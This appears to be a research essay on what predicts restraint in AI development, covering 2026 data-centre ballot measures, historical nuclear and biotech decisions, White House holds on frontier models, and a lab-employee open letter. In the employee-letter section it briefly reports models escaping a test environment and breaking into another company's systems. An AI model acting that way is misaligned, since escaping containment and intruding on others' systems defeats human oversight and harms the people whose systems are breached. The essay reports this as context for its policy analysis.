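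The advertisements often didn't mention AI. Koltai (2026) reported in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that one arm of Leading the Future praised the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another advertisement called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The network evidently didn't expect voters to choose a candidate for being friendly to AI companies.

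In a poll reported by Common Dreams (2026), about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI super PACs. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, co-sponsored the poll. The question told respondents where the candidate's funding came from, but viewers of an advertisement about MAGA were not told that AI super PACs had paid for it.

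It also isn't clear that donors got what they wanted from the winners. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose. McAdams, another winner it supported, called for "federal guardrails". But Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 56 seats, so a few allies in either party could be enough for the network to stop a strict bill.

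### The new Congress

The members elected in November take their seats in January 2027, so they have not yet voted on any legislation. They include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, one of the main authors of Colorado's original AI Act. Some Democrats have called for hearings or restrictions, and Senator Bernie Sanders has used the local votes to argue for a national ban on data centres.

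The Cato Institute, which opposes such a ban, expected the White House to resist broad regulation. It thought Congress might still agree on narrower subjects, such as privacy or children's use of chatbots, and that the states would be more active. Rules on those two subjects would mostly affect how people use AI, so they would probably do little to slow the training of new models.

### When voters make the decision themselves

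Opinion had much more direct effects in local votes. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers, so they weren't simply voting "no" on every measure. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

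Other trackers have slightly different totals. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* relied on Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which listed 45 measures. That tracker includes any measure whose question is itself about data centres, even an advisory one that officials can ignore. The general result is the same whichever tracker is used.

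Overall, 77% of voters voted against data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), close to the 76% in the exit poll. National proposals with that much support often fail, but this majority won nearly every local vote because all except the advisory questions were binding. Party made little difference. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Mills that places that restricted data centres differed little in how Democratic or Republican they were.

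Money doesn't seem to have changed much either. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claimed that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has reason to exaggerate, but even if the true ratio was far lower, the companies gained little from their spending.

The 40 wins don't mean that every American town would vote the same way. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and people are more likely to collect signatures where they expect to win. Towns whose residents are happy to have a data centre have no reason to vote on banning one. Since nearly all the measures had the same result, we can't learn from them which differences in opinion between towns affect the outcome.

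The number of measures grew quickly during the year. An April copy of Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) listed at least five. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because campaigners still had months to qualify measures for the November ballot. But putting a question to voters takes effort, so the measures are stronger evidence than poll answers that people care about the issue.

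### What the measures stop

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Some of its towns banned data centres outright, but many of the measures there and elsewhere set narrower limits:

| Type of measure | Example | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio | Build in another town |
| Limit on electricity | Trenton and Sunbury, Ohio, at 25 megawatts | Build a smaller data centre |
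| Limit on water | A ten-year ban in Kansas on sites using over 100,000 gallons a day | Use a cooling system that needs less water |
| Temporary halt | Some measures with limits such as 180 days | Wait and apply again |
| Advisory question | Several towns in Illinois | Build if officials still approve |

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) described the Kansas ban, which only another public vote can lift. The ban sets a limit of 25 megawatts. The largest AI training sites need hundreds of megawatts, so for a frontier lab it is close to a complete ban.

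The measures have much less effect on projects that already have permission. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explained that state law often protects developers' "vested rights", so a new rule can't take away an approval they already hold. Ohio had more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and those with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Any effect on capacity is therefore probably years away.

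People also had reasons unrelated to the pace of AI to vote for these measures. Residents told WVXU they were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects secret. Views of AI probably played some part, since people in CBS News' exit poll who thought AI would do more harm than good were more opposed to local data centres. But someone who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill may not mind if the company builds it far away.

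The Ohio Chamber of Commerce replied that towns with restrictions would lose investment, jobs and tax revenue. Its research foundation estimated past and planned data-centre investment in the state at $40 billion through 2030. The Cato Institute agreed that data centres bring benefits but argued that local communities should be free to accept or refuse them.

### The Texas halt

Texas matters to the pace of AI because it accounts for roughly a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to a GLJ Research estimate reported by the Free Press Journal. In 2025, Governor Greg Abbott predicted that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as public opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres.

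Abbott is one of the clearest cases of a politician changing course as opinion turned against AI infrastructure. He had supported the industry, but he moved closer to what voters wanted while facing an election. Concern about the electricity supply could also have influenced him.

He also announced a stronger pause than the state carried out. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials then shut down the automatic system that granted them. Nazzaro and Frazin reported that his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only". A coder should record restraint from the date permits actually stopped, and only for projects that needed a permit.

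Hinojosa won after promising a moratorium of her own. Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (2026) reports that the incoming Democratic governors of Georgia and Ohio made similar promises. None of the three had taken office by the end of November, and a moratorium may also need the state legislature's support, so these elections can't yet count as restraint.

### Less computing power, or the same amount elsewhere?

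Measuring how much computing power companies have lost requires adding up blocked capacity in megawatts, not just counting ballot measures, and the total depends heavily on how "blocked" is defined. Suppose a company wants one 300-megawatt data centre and applies in three towns to improve its chances. Two refuse, and it builds in the third. Adding up the refusals would give 600 megawatts blocked, although the company built everything it wanted.

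A useful count would therefore follow each project after the refusal. It would separate projects that a government rejected from those the developer withdrew, and record delayed projects as delayed rather than cancelled. It would also leave out projects that failed for lack of money or customers. Capacity would count as lost only if the company didn't replace it by the project's planned opening date.

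If Ohio lost all of the Chamber's $40 billion, which includes money that companies have already spent, the loss would equal about 5% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, because the companies' forecasts include chips and spending outside the United States, while the Chamber's figure may leave out some equipment. But it suggests that refusals in a few dozen towns would not slow the whole industry unless many more places followed.

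A moratorium in Texas could have a larger effect. For example, companies might plan to open 100 gigawatts of capacity across the country, including 25 in Texas. If 15 of those 25 already had permission, a moratorium would affect the other 10. If half of that moved to other states, the country would lose 5 gigawatts, or 5% of the planned total. The share that moves is the hardest figure to estimate. It would be high if only Texas acted, but much lower if Ohio, Georgia and other states also refused new data centres.

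Several analysts expected projects to move to other states, and the Cato Institute thought some might leave the country. It cited Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and Elon Musk's interest in putting data centres in space. Google also expands abroad for other reasons, so the announcement alone doesn't show that it is spending the money in Malaysia because an American project was refused. Showing that would require finding an American project that Google had dropped and tracing its budget to Malaysia.

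The data centres that matter most to the pace of AI, those used to train models, may be the easiest to relocate. Companies have some reason to run chatbots near their users, who are waiting for answers, but they can train models almost anywhere with enough electricity. Few places can supply hundreds of megawatts quickly, though, and a company that loses one such site may have to wait years for another.

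Refusing new data centres also makes existing ones more valuable. The National Law Review noted that their owners face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. A frontier lab that already has enough computing power for its next few models could therefore gain an advantage over rivals that still need to build data centres, even if the whole industry grows more slowly.

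## Do the views of officials and government scientists predict what states do?

In two decisions about nuclear weapons, President Harry Truman's government went ahead even though many of the scientists who knew most about the weapon wanted restraint. We might expect the views of officials and government scientists to predict government decisions better than public polls do, because these people often learn about a new technology years before voters, and some can take their concerns straight to a president. The two nuclear decisions are good tests of this because most of the records are now open.

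### The Chicago scientists in 1945

Before Germany was defeated, almost no scientist on the atomic bomb project objected to developing the bomb, as Galison and Bernstein found in *In Any Light* (1989). The scientists who dissented in 1945 objected to using the finished bomb on Japan, so their dissent is a test of whether a government listens to its scientists, but not of whether scientists can slow development.

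On 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised War Secretary Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the atomic bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory responded ten days later in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), arguing that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent one. They wanted to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

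Franck and colleagues also doubted that the public would support the atomic bomb, because polls had shown that Americans opposed using poison gas even if it would shorten the war. But in a Gallup poll taken just after the bombings, 85% of Americans approved of them.

Stimson's committee had a panel of four scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. In mid-June, the panel reported that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. The government therefore had scientific advice on both sides, and the scientists with the best access to Stimson supported the existing plan.

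In July, the physicist Leo Szilard organised a petition to Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory and also sat on the panel of four, then had its director, Farrington Daniels, poll the staff. Section chiefs showed the questions to some of the people in their groups, who each put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the eligible academic staff:

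| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at the least cost in American soldiers' lives | 23 | 15% |
| "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Hold an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
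| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could cite these results as support, since about 87% chose an option that allowed full military use if Japan kept fighting, and about 85% chose something other than immediate full use. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It might have meant dropping a bomb on an empty bay or on a naval base full of people.

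Compton sent the results to the army on 24 July, and the next day the army issued the order to bomb Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had the petition classified and kept it from Truman, according to WGBH. The public couldn't read the Franck report until May 1946, when a magazine founded by Chicago scientists printed it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016).

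To prevail, the dissenters would have needed to reach Truman before June by a route Groves didn't control and to have Oppenheimer's panel on their side. Even that might not have been enough, because Truman wanted to end the war quickly and only 13% of the scientists polled wanted to rule out military use.

### The hydrogen bomb

The 1949 dispute was about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which officials called the "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion in a form of hydrogen. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, some American scientists and politicians called for a crash programme to build the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do.

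Eight of the nine advisers, including Oppenheimer as chair, met in October, and none supported a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, so doubts about whether it would work weren't their main reason for not supporting it. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to renounce it only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same.

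The advisers also had a military argument. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. Lee DuBridge, one of the eight, estimated that about 30 atomic bombs could be as effective as one Super against any realistic target. According to Galison and Bernstein, he then calculated that one Super would use material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

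But supporters of the Super were more worried about what would happen if only the Soviet Union had one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, called that prospect "intolerable", and DuBridge's calculation didn't cover that case. The advisers had argued that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

Officials disagreed so much that a forecast based on "official opinion" would have depended on whom the forecaster asked:

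| Who | Position on developing the Super |
|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | 8–0 against a crash programme |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 3–2 against |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | For |
| Truman's committee of three | One for, one against, one likely to support it |

The commissioners could normally have approved a new type of weapon themselves, but they referred this one to the president because they considered it so destructive, as they explained in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Truman then appointed the committee of three: the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb; Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured it; and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who had the deciding vote. Acheson had asked Oppenheimer for his case and rejected it. A colleague remembered Acheson asking how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary"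 to disarm by example.

On 31 January 1950, the three men brought Truman a recommendation to proceed. Lilienthal signed it but told Truman about his objections. The meeting lasted only a few minutes, and by one later account, Truman's main question was whether the Russians could build the bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, Truman (1950) ordered work to find out if the weapon was feasible and left the scale and pace of that work to the commission and the Defense Department. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he described this as continuing existing work. That March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, Truman approved a larger and more urgent programme.

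The scientists' preferences were a poor guide to what Truman would do, but their expectations were a much better one. Lilienthal's diary records Rabi telling the October meeting that the decision to go ahead would be made whatever they said. After his talk with Acheson, Oppenheimer also expected Truman to proceed. Forecasters should therefore ask a government's advisers what they think will happen as well as what they want.

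The advisers would have had a better chance if they had persuaded Acheson. The plan by Fermi and Rabi might have appealed to him more than the majority's, because it let the United States build the bomb if the Soviet Union refused to make a pledge or broke it. Rabi later regretted that the advisers had gone home after their meeting while the bomb's supporters lobbied in Washington. But Galison and Bernstein conclude that Truman already wanted to build the bomb when he appointed the committee of three, so more lobbying may have come too late.

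Historians also disagree about whether following the advice would have been wise. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the United States could have waited without much danger. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, believed that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

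### Asilomar

Biologists did restrain their own research in the 1970s. They had learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria could spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including ones that would insert genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Researchers seem to have largely complied.

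In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under safety precautions matched to the risk, while the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the recommendations into rules for its grants in 1976. It began to loosen them within a few years, as experience made the risks seem smaller than feared.

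The scientists at Asilomar succeeded partly because many of them ran the laboratories in question and could postpone the experiments themselves, whereas Oppenheimer had to persuade a president. Because the experts held much of the authority, Asilomar is weaker evidence that expert opinion predicts what governments do. They were also asking for only a short delay in a few kinds of experiment, and no general was warning them that a rival would use the results to win a war. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme, which a voluntary agreement among scientists in other countries couldn't stop.

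### What officials think about AI

Local US officials became more supportive of AI regulation between 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit polling organisation, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

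ChatGPT was released between the two surveys and may have influenced both officials and legislators. President Joe Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, which fits the trend. But Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025, even though most Republican local officials had favoured regulation when last surveyed. Local officials have no vote on executive orders, so the survey covered the wrong officials for predicting this decision.

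Local officials have authority over many data centres. Yet 57% of those surveyed by Hatz and colleagues thought their government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half felt too poorly informed to make them. By 2026, dozens of places were voting on data centres. The survey covered general regulation, so we can't use it to predict which councils would grant a permit.

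National-security experts are closer to the decisions that affect frontier labs. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It chose them for their relevant experience rather than at random, and 93% had worked on AI policy. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reported that most expected AI systems with roughly human-level general abilities within a few years. Over half thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was already at or above the level they found acceptable.

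The institute's chief executive described the respondents as people who have to make the decisions. Some were serving in government, but others were former under secretaries and retired generals, who can advise but no longer decide. Someone who believes that a risk is too high also would not necessarily delay a model. Some might prefer to speed up American development because they trust American labs more than foreign ones.

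The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, mostly asking for forecasts for 2035. Brandt and Segal reported in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI development, and 75% expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The respondents' expertise gives them no formal authority, so the survey doesn't show what the people in charge want. But as Rabi's example suggests, outsiders may be able to predict what those people will do. If these experts are right about accidents, incidents at the labs will predict new rules better than another poll of officials.

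### Do politicians know what voters want?

Officials who try to follow public opinion may misjudge it. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 American state politicians to estimate their constituents' support for various policies, then compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in each district. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than they actually were, and Republicans made the larger errors. One possible reason is that Republican citizens had contacted politicians more often, so politicians heard from an unrepresentative group.

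One objection is that the polls were wrong and the politicians had a better idea of how people would vote. For example, national polls put support for background checks on gun buyers above 80%, but in 2016 Maine's voters narrowly rejected a measure that would have extended the checks to most private sales. Politicians may also pay most attention to the people who vote in their party's primary. Broockman and Skovron found similar errors when they looked only at voters, which weakens this objection but doesn't settle what would happen in a real campaign.

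Better information may not make legislators much more accurate about public opinion. In a later experiment, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards.

There doesn't seem to be a similar test on AI. Researchers would need to ask legislators how many of their constituents think AI is developing too fast, then compare the answers with polls in the same districts. If legislators' guesses were well below two-thirds, this might help explain why AI laws are weaker than the public wants. If their guesses were accurate, something else would have to explain the gap, such as lobbying or legislators' belief that voters don't care enough to punish them.

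### When the White House held models back

The Trump administration first removed Biden's rules on safety reviews for frontier models but later changed direction, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

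On 12 June, the Commerce Department went further with Anthropic, ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. Wheatley (2026) called the export ban abrupt in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*. Officials were concerned about the models' ability to help with hacking. Two weeks later, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 and was moving towards allowing Fable 5 back as well, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

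The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026) traced the request to the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, and reported that around 20 business customers might get early access. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Altman complied but said publicly that he didn't like the government choosing OpenAI's customers.

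OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen a rival lose access to its own models under a binding order. In July, sources told CNBC that the administration was now deciding who could use the newest models, while a White House official denied that it approved companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

Both June cases count as restraint because the companies had been ready to offer the models more widely. The restraint applied to release, and neither company had to stop training. OpenAI expected its delay to last only weeks.

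The decisions matched what most Americans wanted, but public opinion was a poor predictor of them, because Trump had gone against the same majority when he removed Biden's rules. His general opposition to slowing AI would also have been a poor predictor. The best predictor was the arrival of models that officials considered dangerous if hackers used them. Gold found that companies were confused about which agency was in charge, so even a forecaster who knew officials' views might not have known whose views would affect the decision.

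In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep models from British testers until it was sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This would reduce outside testing without necessarily delaying a release, so a hold on a model isn't always a precaution against the model itself.

### Who decides in China?

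China's leaders have set out their priorities in plans that give a forecaster a reasonable starting point. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2025, it called for AI to spread rapidly through the economy. The top leadership also wants China to depend less on foreign technology, which can conflict with developing AI quickly. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. The companies wanted the chips, so a forecast based on their views would have been wrong.

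The government also controls the release of many models. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have generally had to register them with the authorities, who check for problems including forbidden political content. Experts and companies had some influence on these rules. The first draft required AI output to be true and accurate, which no company could guarantee. After receiving comments, regulators softened this requirement and exempted research that wasn't offered to the public. They mostly regulated use and left companies free to train more capable models.

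It is harder to tell whether ordinary citizens influence the pace of AI. Chinese officials respond to some public pressure. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help getting welfare payments to 2,103 county governments, and about a third replied. Counties were more likely to respond if the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. But the county officials who handle such requests have no say over a national AI plan.

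Polls are also less reliable where fear of the consequences may lead people to misstate their views, which researchers call preference falsification. In an experiment by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, more than 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but between 50% and 70% did when the method hid individual answers. People may be more candid about AI than about the party, but the government's support for AI could make criticism feel risky.

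Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found no clear preference in China for safety over innovation. If that reflects what people really think, the public and the leadership may agree on fast development, and we can't infer from China's record so far what would happen if they disagreed.

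## What do lab employees want, and when have they changed a company's course?

Lab employees often learn about a dangerous model before any official does. Many could also pressure their employer by leaving for a well-paid job at a rival, an option the Chicago scientists who signed Szilard's petition didn't have. Their views might therefore predict a lab's decisions better than public polls do. There doesn't seem to be a poll of a random sample of frontier-lab staff on how fast AI should develop, so the evidence comes from one large open letter, some interviews, a few weak surveys and the results of past staff campaigns.

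### What the Pacing the Frontier letter asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people, nearly all of them employees of the leading AI companies, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers worried that AI systems would soon do much of the work of building their own successors, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

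The letter didn't ask any company to slow down, though some headlines suggested it did, including ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the wording let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down.

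The signers held different views on a slowdown. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought humanity had to coordinate one to survive. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but wanted a plan for one. Another OpenAI employee signed but said they were "not in favor of stopping". Counting all three as supporters of restraint would overstate how many employees want their own lab to hold back now.

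Several people with authority over training runs also signed the letter, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." His objection had force because, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out, the signers included chief executives who set the pace of development themselves.

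The usual argument is that labs face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by continuing, whatever its rivals do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view in the industry that no lab could risk slowing down alone. A chief executive's signature in support of a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of what the company will do next.

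### Who signed, and who didn't

Andrew Trask, who founded the privacy research group OpenMined, counted the signatures at three companies and divided each count by the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn. The last column below adds a calculation of total support if half of the people who didn't sign agreed with the letter.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Support if half of the others agreed |
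|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 54.9% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 51.7% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 51.0% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 52.1% |

If every signer meant it, between 9.8% and 100% of Anthropic's staff agreed with the letter, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences, been on holiday or never seen it. The share of staff who signed was five times as high at Anthropic as at Google, but if half of the non-signers at each company agreed, nearly the same share of staff would have agreed at both. We would learn more from an anonymous survey of 300 randomly chosen employees per company than from all 1,095 signatures, since the survey would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

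The denominators are also rough, because some people leave a job without updating LinkedIn and others have no profile. At Google, the counts of signers and employees cover different groups. Alphabet has far more than 100,000 employees, so 10,219 can only be part of the company, but the signers included people from other parts, such as Google Cloud. If 10,219 is the right count for DeepMind, fewer than 1.9% of its staff must have signed.

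The comparison between companies may also reflect how easy it was to sign at each one. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive. Even so, nearly a quarter of the people on the first day's list (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, according to a saved copy (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some people may have signed because their bosses had. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, rejected the suspicion of hidden motives. He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere.

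The number of signatures reached 1,224 within a day or so and was still only a little over 1,300 in early September, according to Fortune (2026). Perhaps the organisers had stopped recruiting by then. Either way, the number changed too little after July to help forecast which month a lab would hold back.

### Interviews and surveys

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to work at one. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

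They agreed much less about what to do. Almost all favoured measures that would make the labs more transparent, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a large response from developers or governments if a system crosses them. One lab researcher expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". Another thought any fixed limit would look silly in hindsight and might block useful work. So a lab employee can think automated research is extremely dangerous and still oppose a rule that would stop it at a set point.

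Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 (14%) took part, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. People who had thought a lot about the danger were probably more willing to talk. The interviews took place almost a year before the Hugging Face incident. Employees described leaders who shared these worries and encouraged discussion of them, which may be the most useful finding for a forecaster. If staff and leaders already think alike, a survey of the staff adds little to what the leaders say.

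Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover people who don't work at the labs, and their results depend heavily on the question. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published work on AI, and almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, put the share who would slow or stop development at more than half. Both figures can be right, because the first leaves out those who would stop development. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about ten points even in a random sample.

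Researchers also seem less worried about catastrophe when a survey doesn't mention it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed the concerns of nearly 4,000 researchers in their own words, and most wrote about more ordinary problems than human extinction. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which asked about extinction directly, the typical respondent gave it a 5% chance. Someone can believe that and still not mention extinction when asked an open question about her concerns.

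The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports employees who report wrongdoing, has designed a survey for staff at six labs, including xAI, whose employees were missing from the July letter. It has promised a report, but the survey page gives no results. The questions cover raising concerns, the obstacles to doing so and how companies respond. The answers could show how much staff hold back their concerns, but not how fast they want AI to develop. Respondents needn't name their employer, so the organisers use questions about workplace details to detect outsiders.

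Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, found that 82% of "AI workers" had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) presented this as silence on safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about a chatbot getting dates wrong would count. "AI workers" can also include people who have never worked on a frontier model, and labs don't publish staff lists from which an outside agency could draw a random sample. People in banks and hospitals keep quiet in meetings too, so without a comparison group we can't tell whether 82% is unusual. The figure is weak evidence that some people hold back, and it doesn't show how many do so at OpenAI or Anthropic.

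### Why staff might hide what they think

An employee who thinks her lab should pause but tells colleagues the schedule is fine is engaging in preference falsification. Staying silent is different, but it also makes the staff look more content than they are. Being honest can have unusually serious consequences for employees at a frontier lab.

Lab employees may receive much of their pay as equity (shares, or rights to shares, that they earn over several years). In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign broad promises not to criticise the company, by threatening to take away equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that the promises would have covered even public facts and lasted indefinitely. OpenAI apologised and said it wouldn't enforce them, and it has since removed the policy, according to The Information. Even without such promises,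 equity gives employees a reason to keep quiet, because a scandal could lower the value of their shares. It may also change what they want. When employees don't dissent, a forecaster can't tell whether they agree with the company or are protecting their shares.

Some employees also risk their visas if they challenge their employer. Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, and those on an H-1B work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing their job. Even employees with secure savings care about their reputations. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme".

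Internal whistleblowing channels don't necessarily remove employees' fear of speaking up. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted whistleblower policies, but The Information reports that both lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets.

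The economist Timur Kuran, who developed the idea of preference falsification, used it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. Suppose five engineers all want a pause. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all five end up speaking. If the second engineer instead waits for two colleagues, only the first ever speaks. All five hold the same opinions in both cases, but an outsider would see unanimous dissent in the first and one isolated dissenter in the second.

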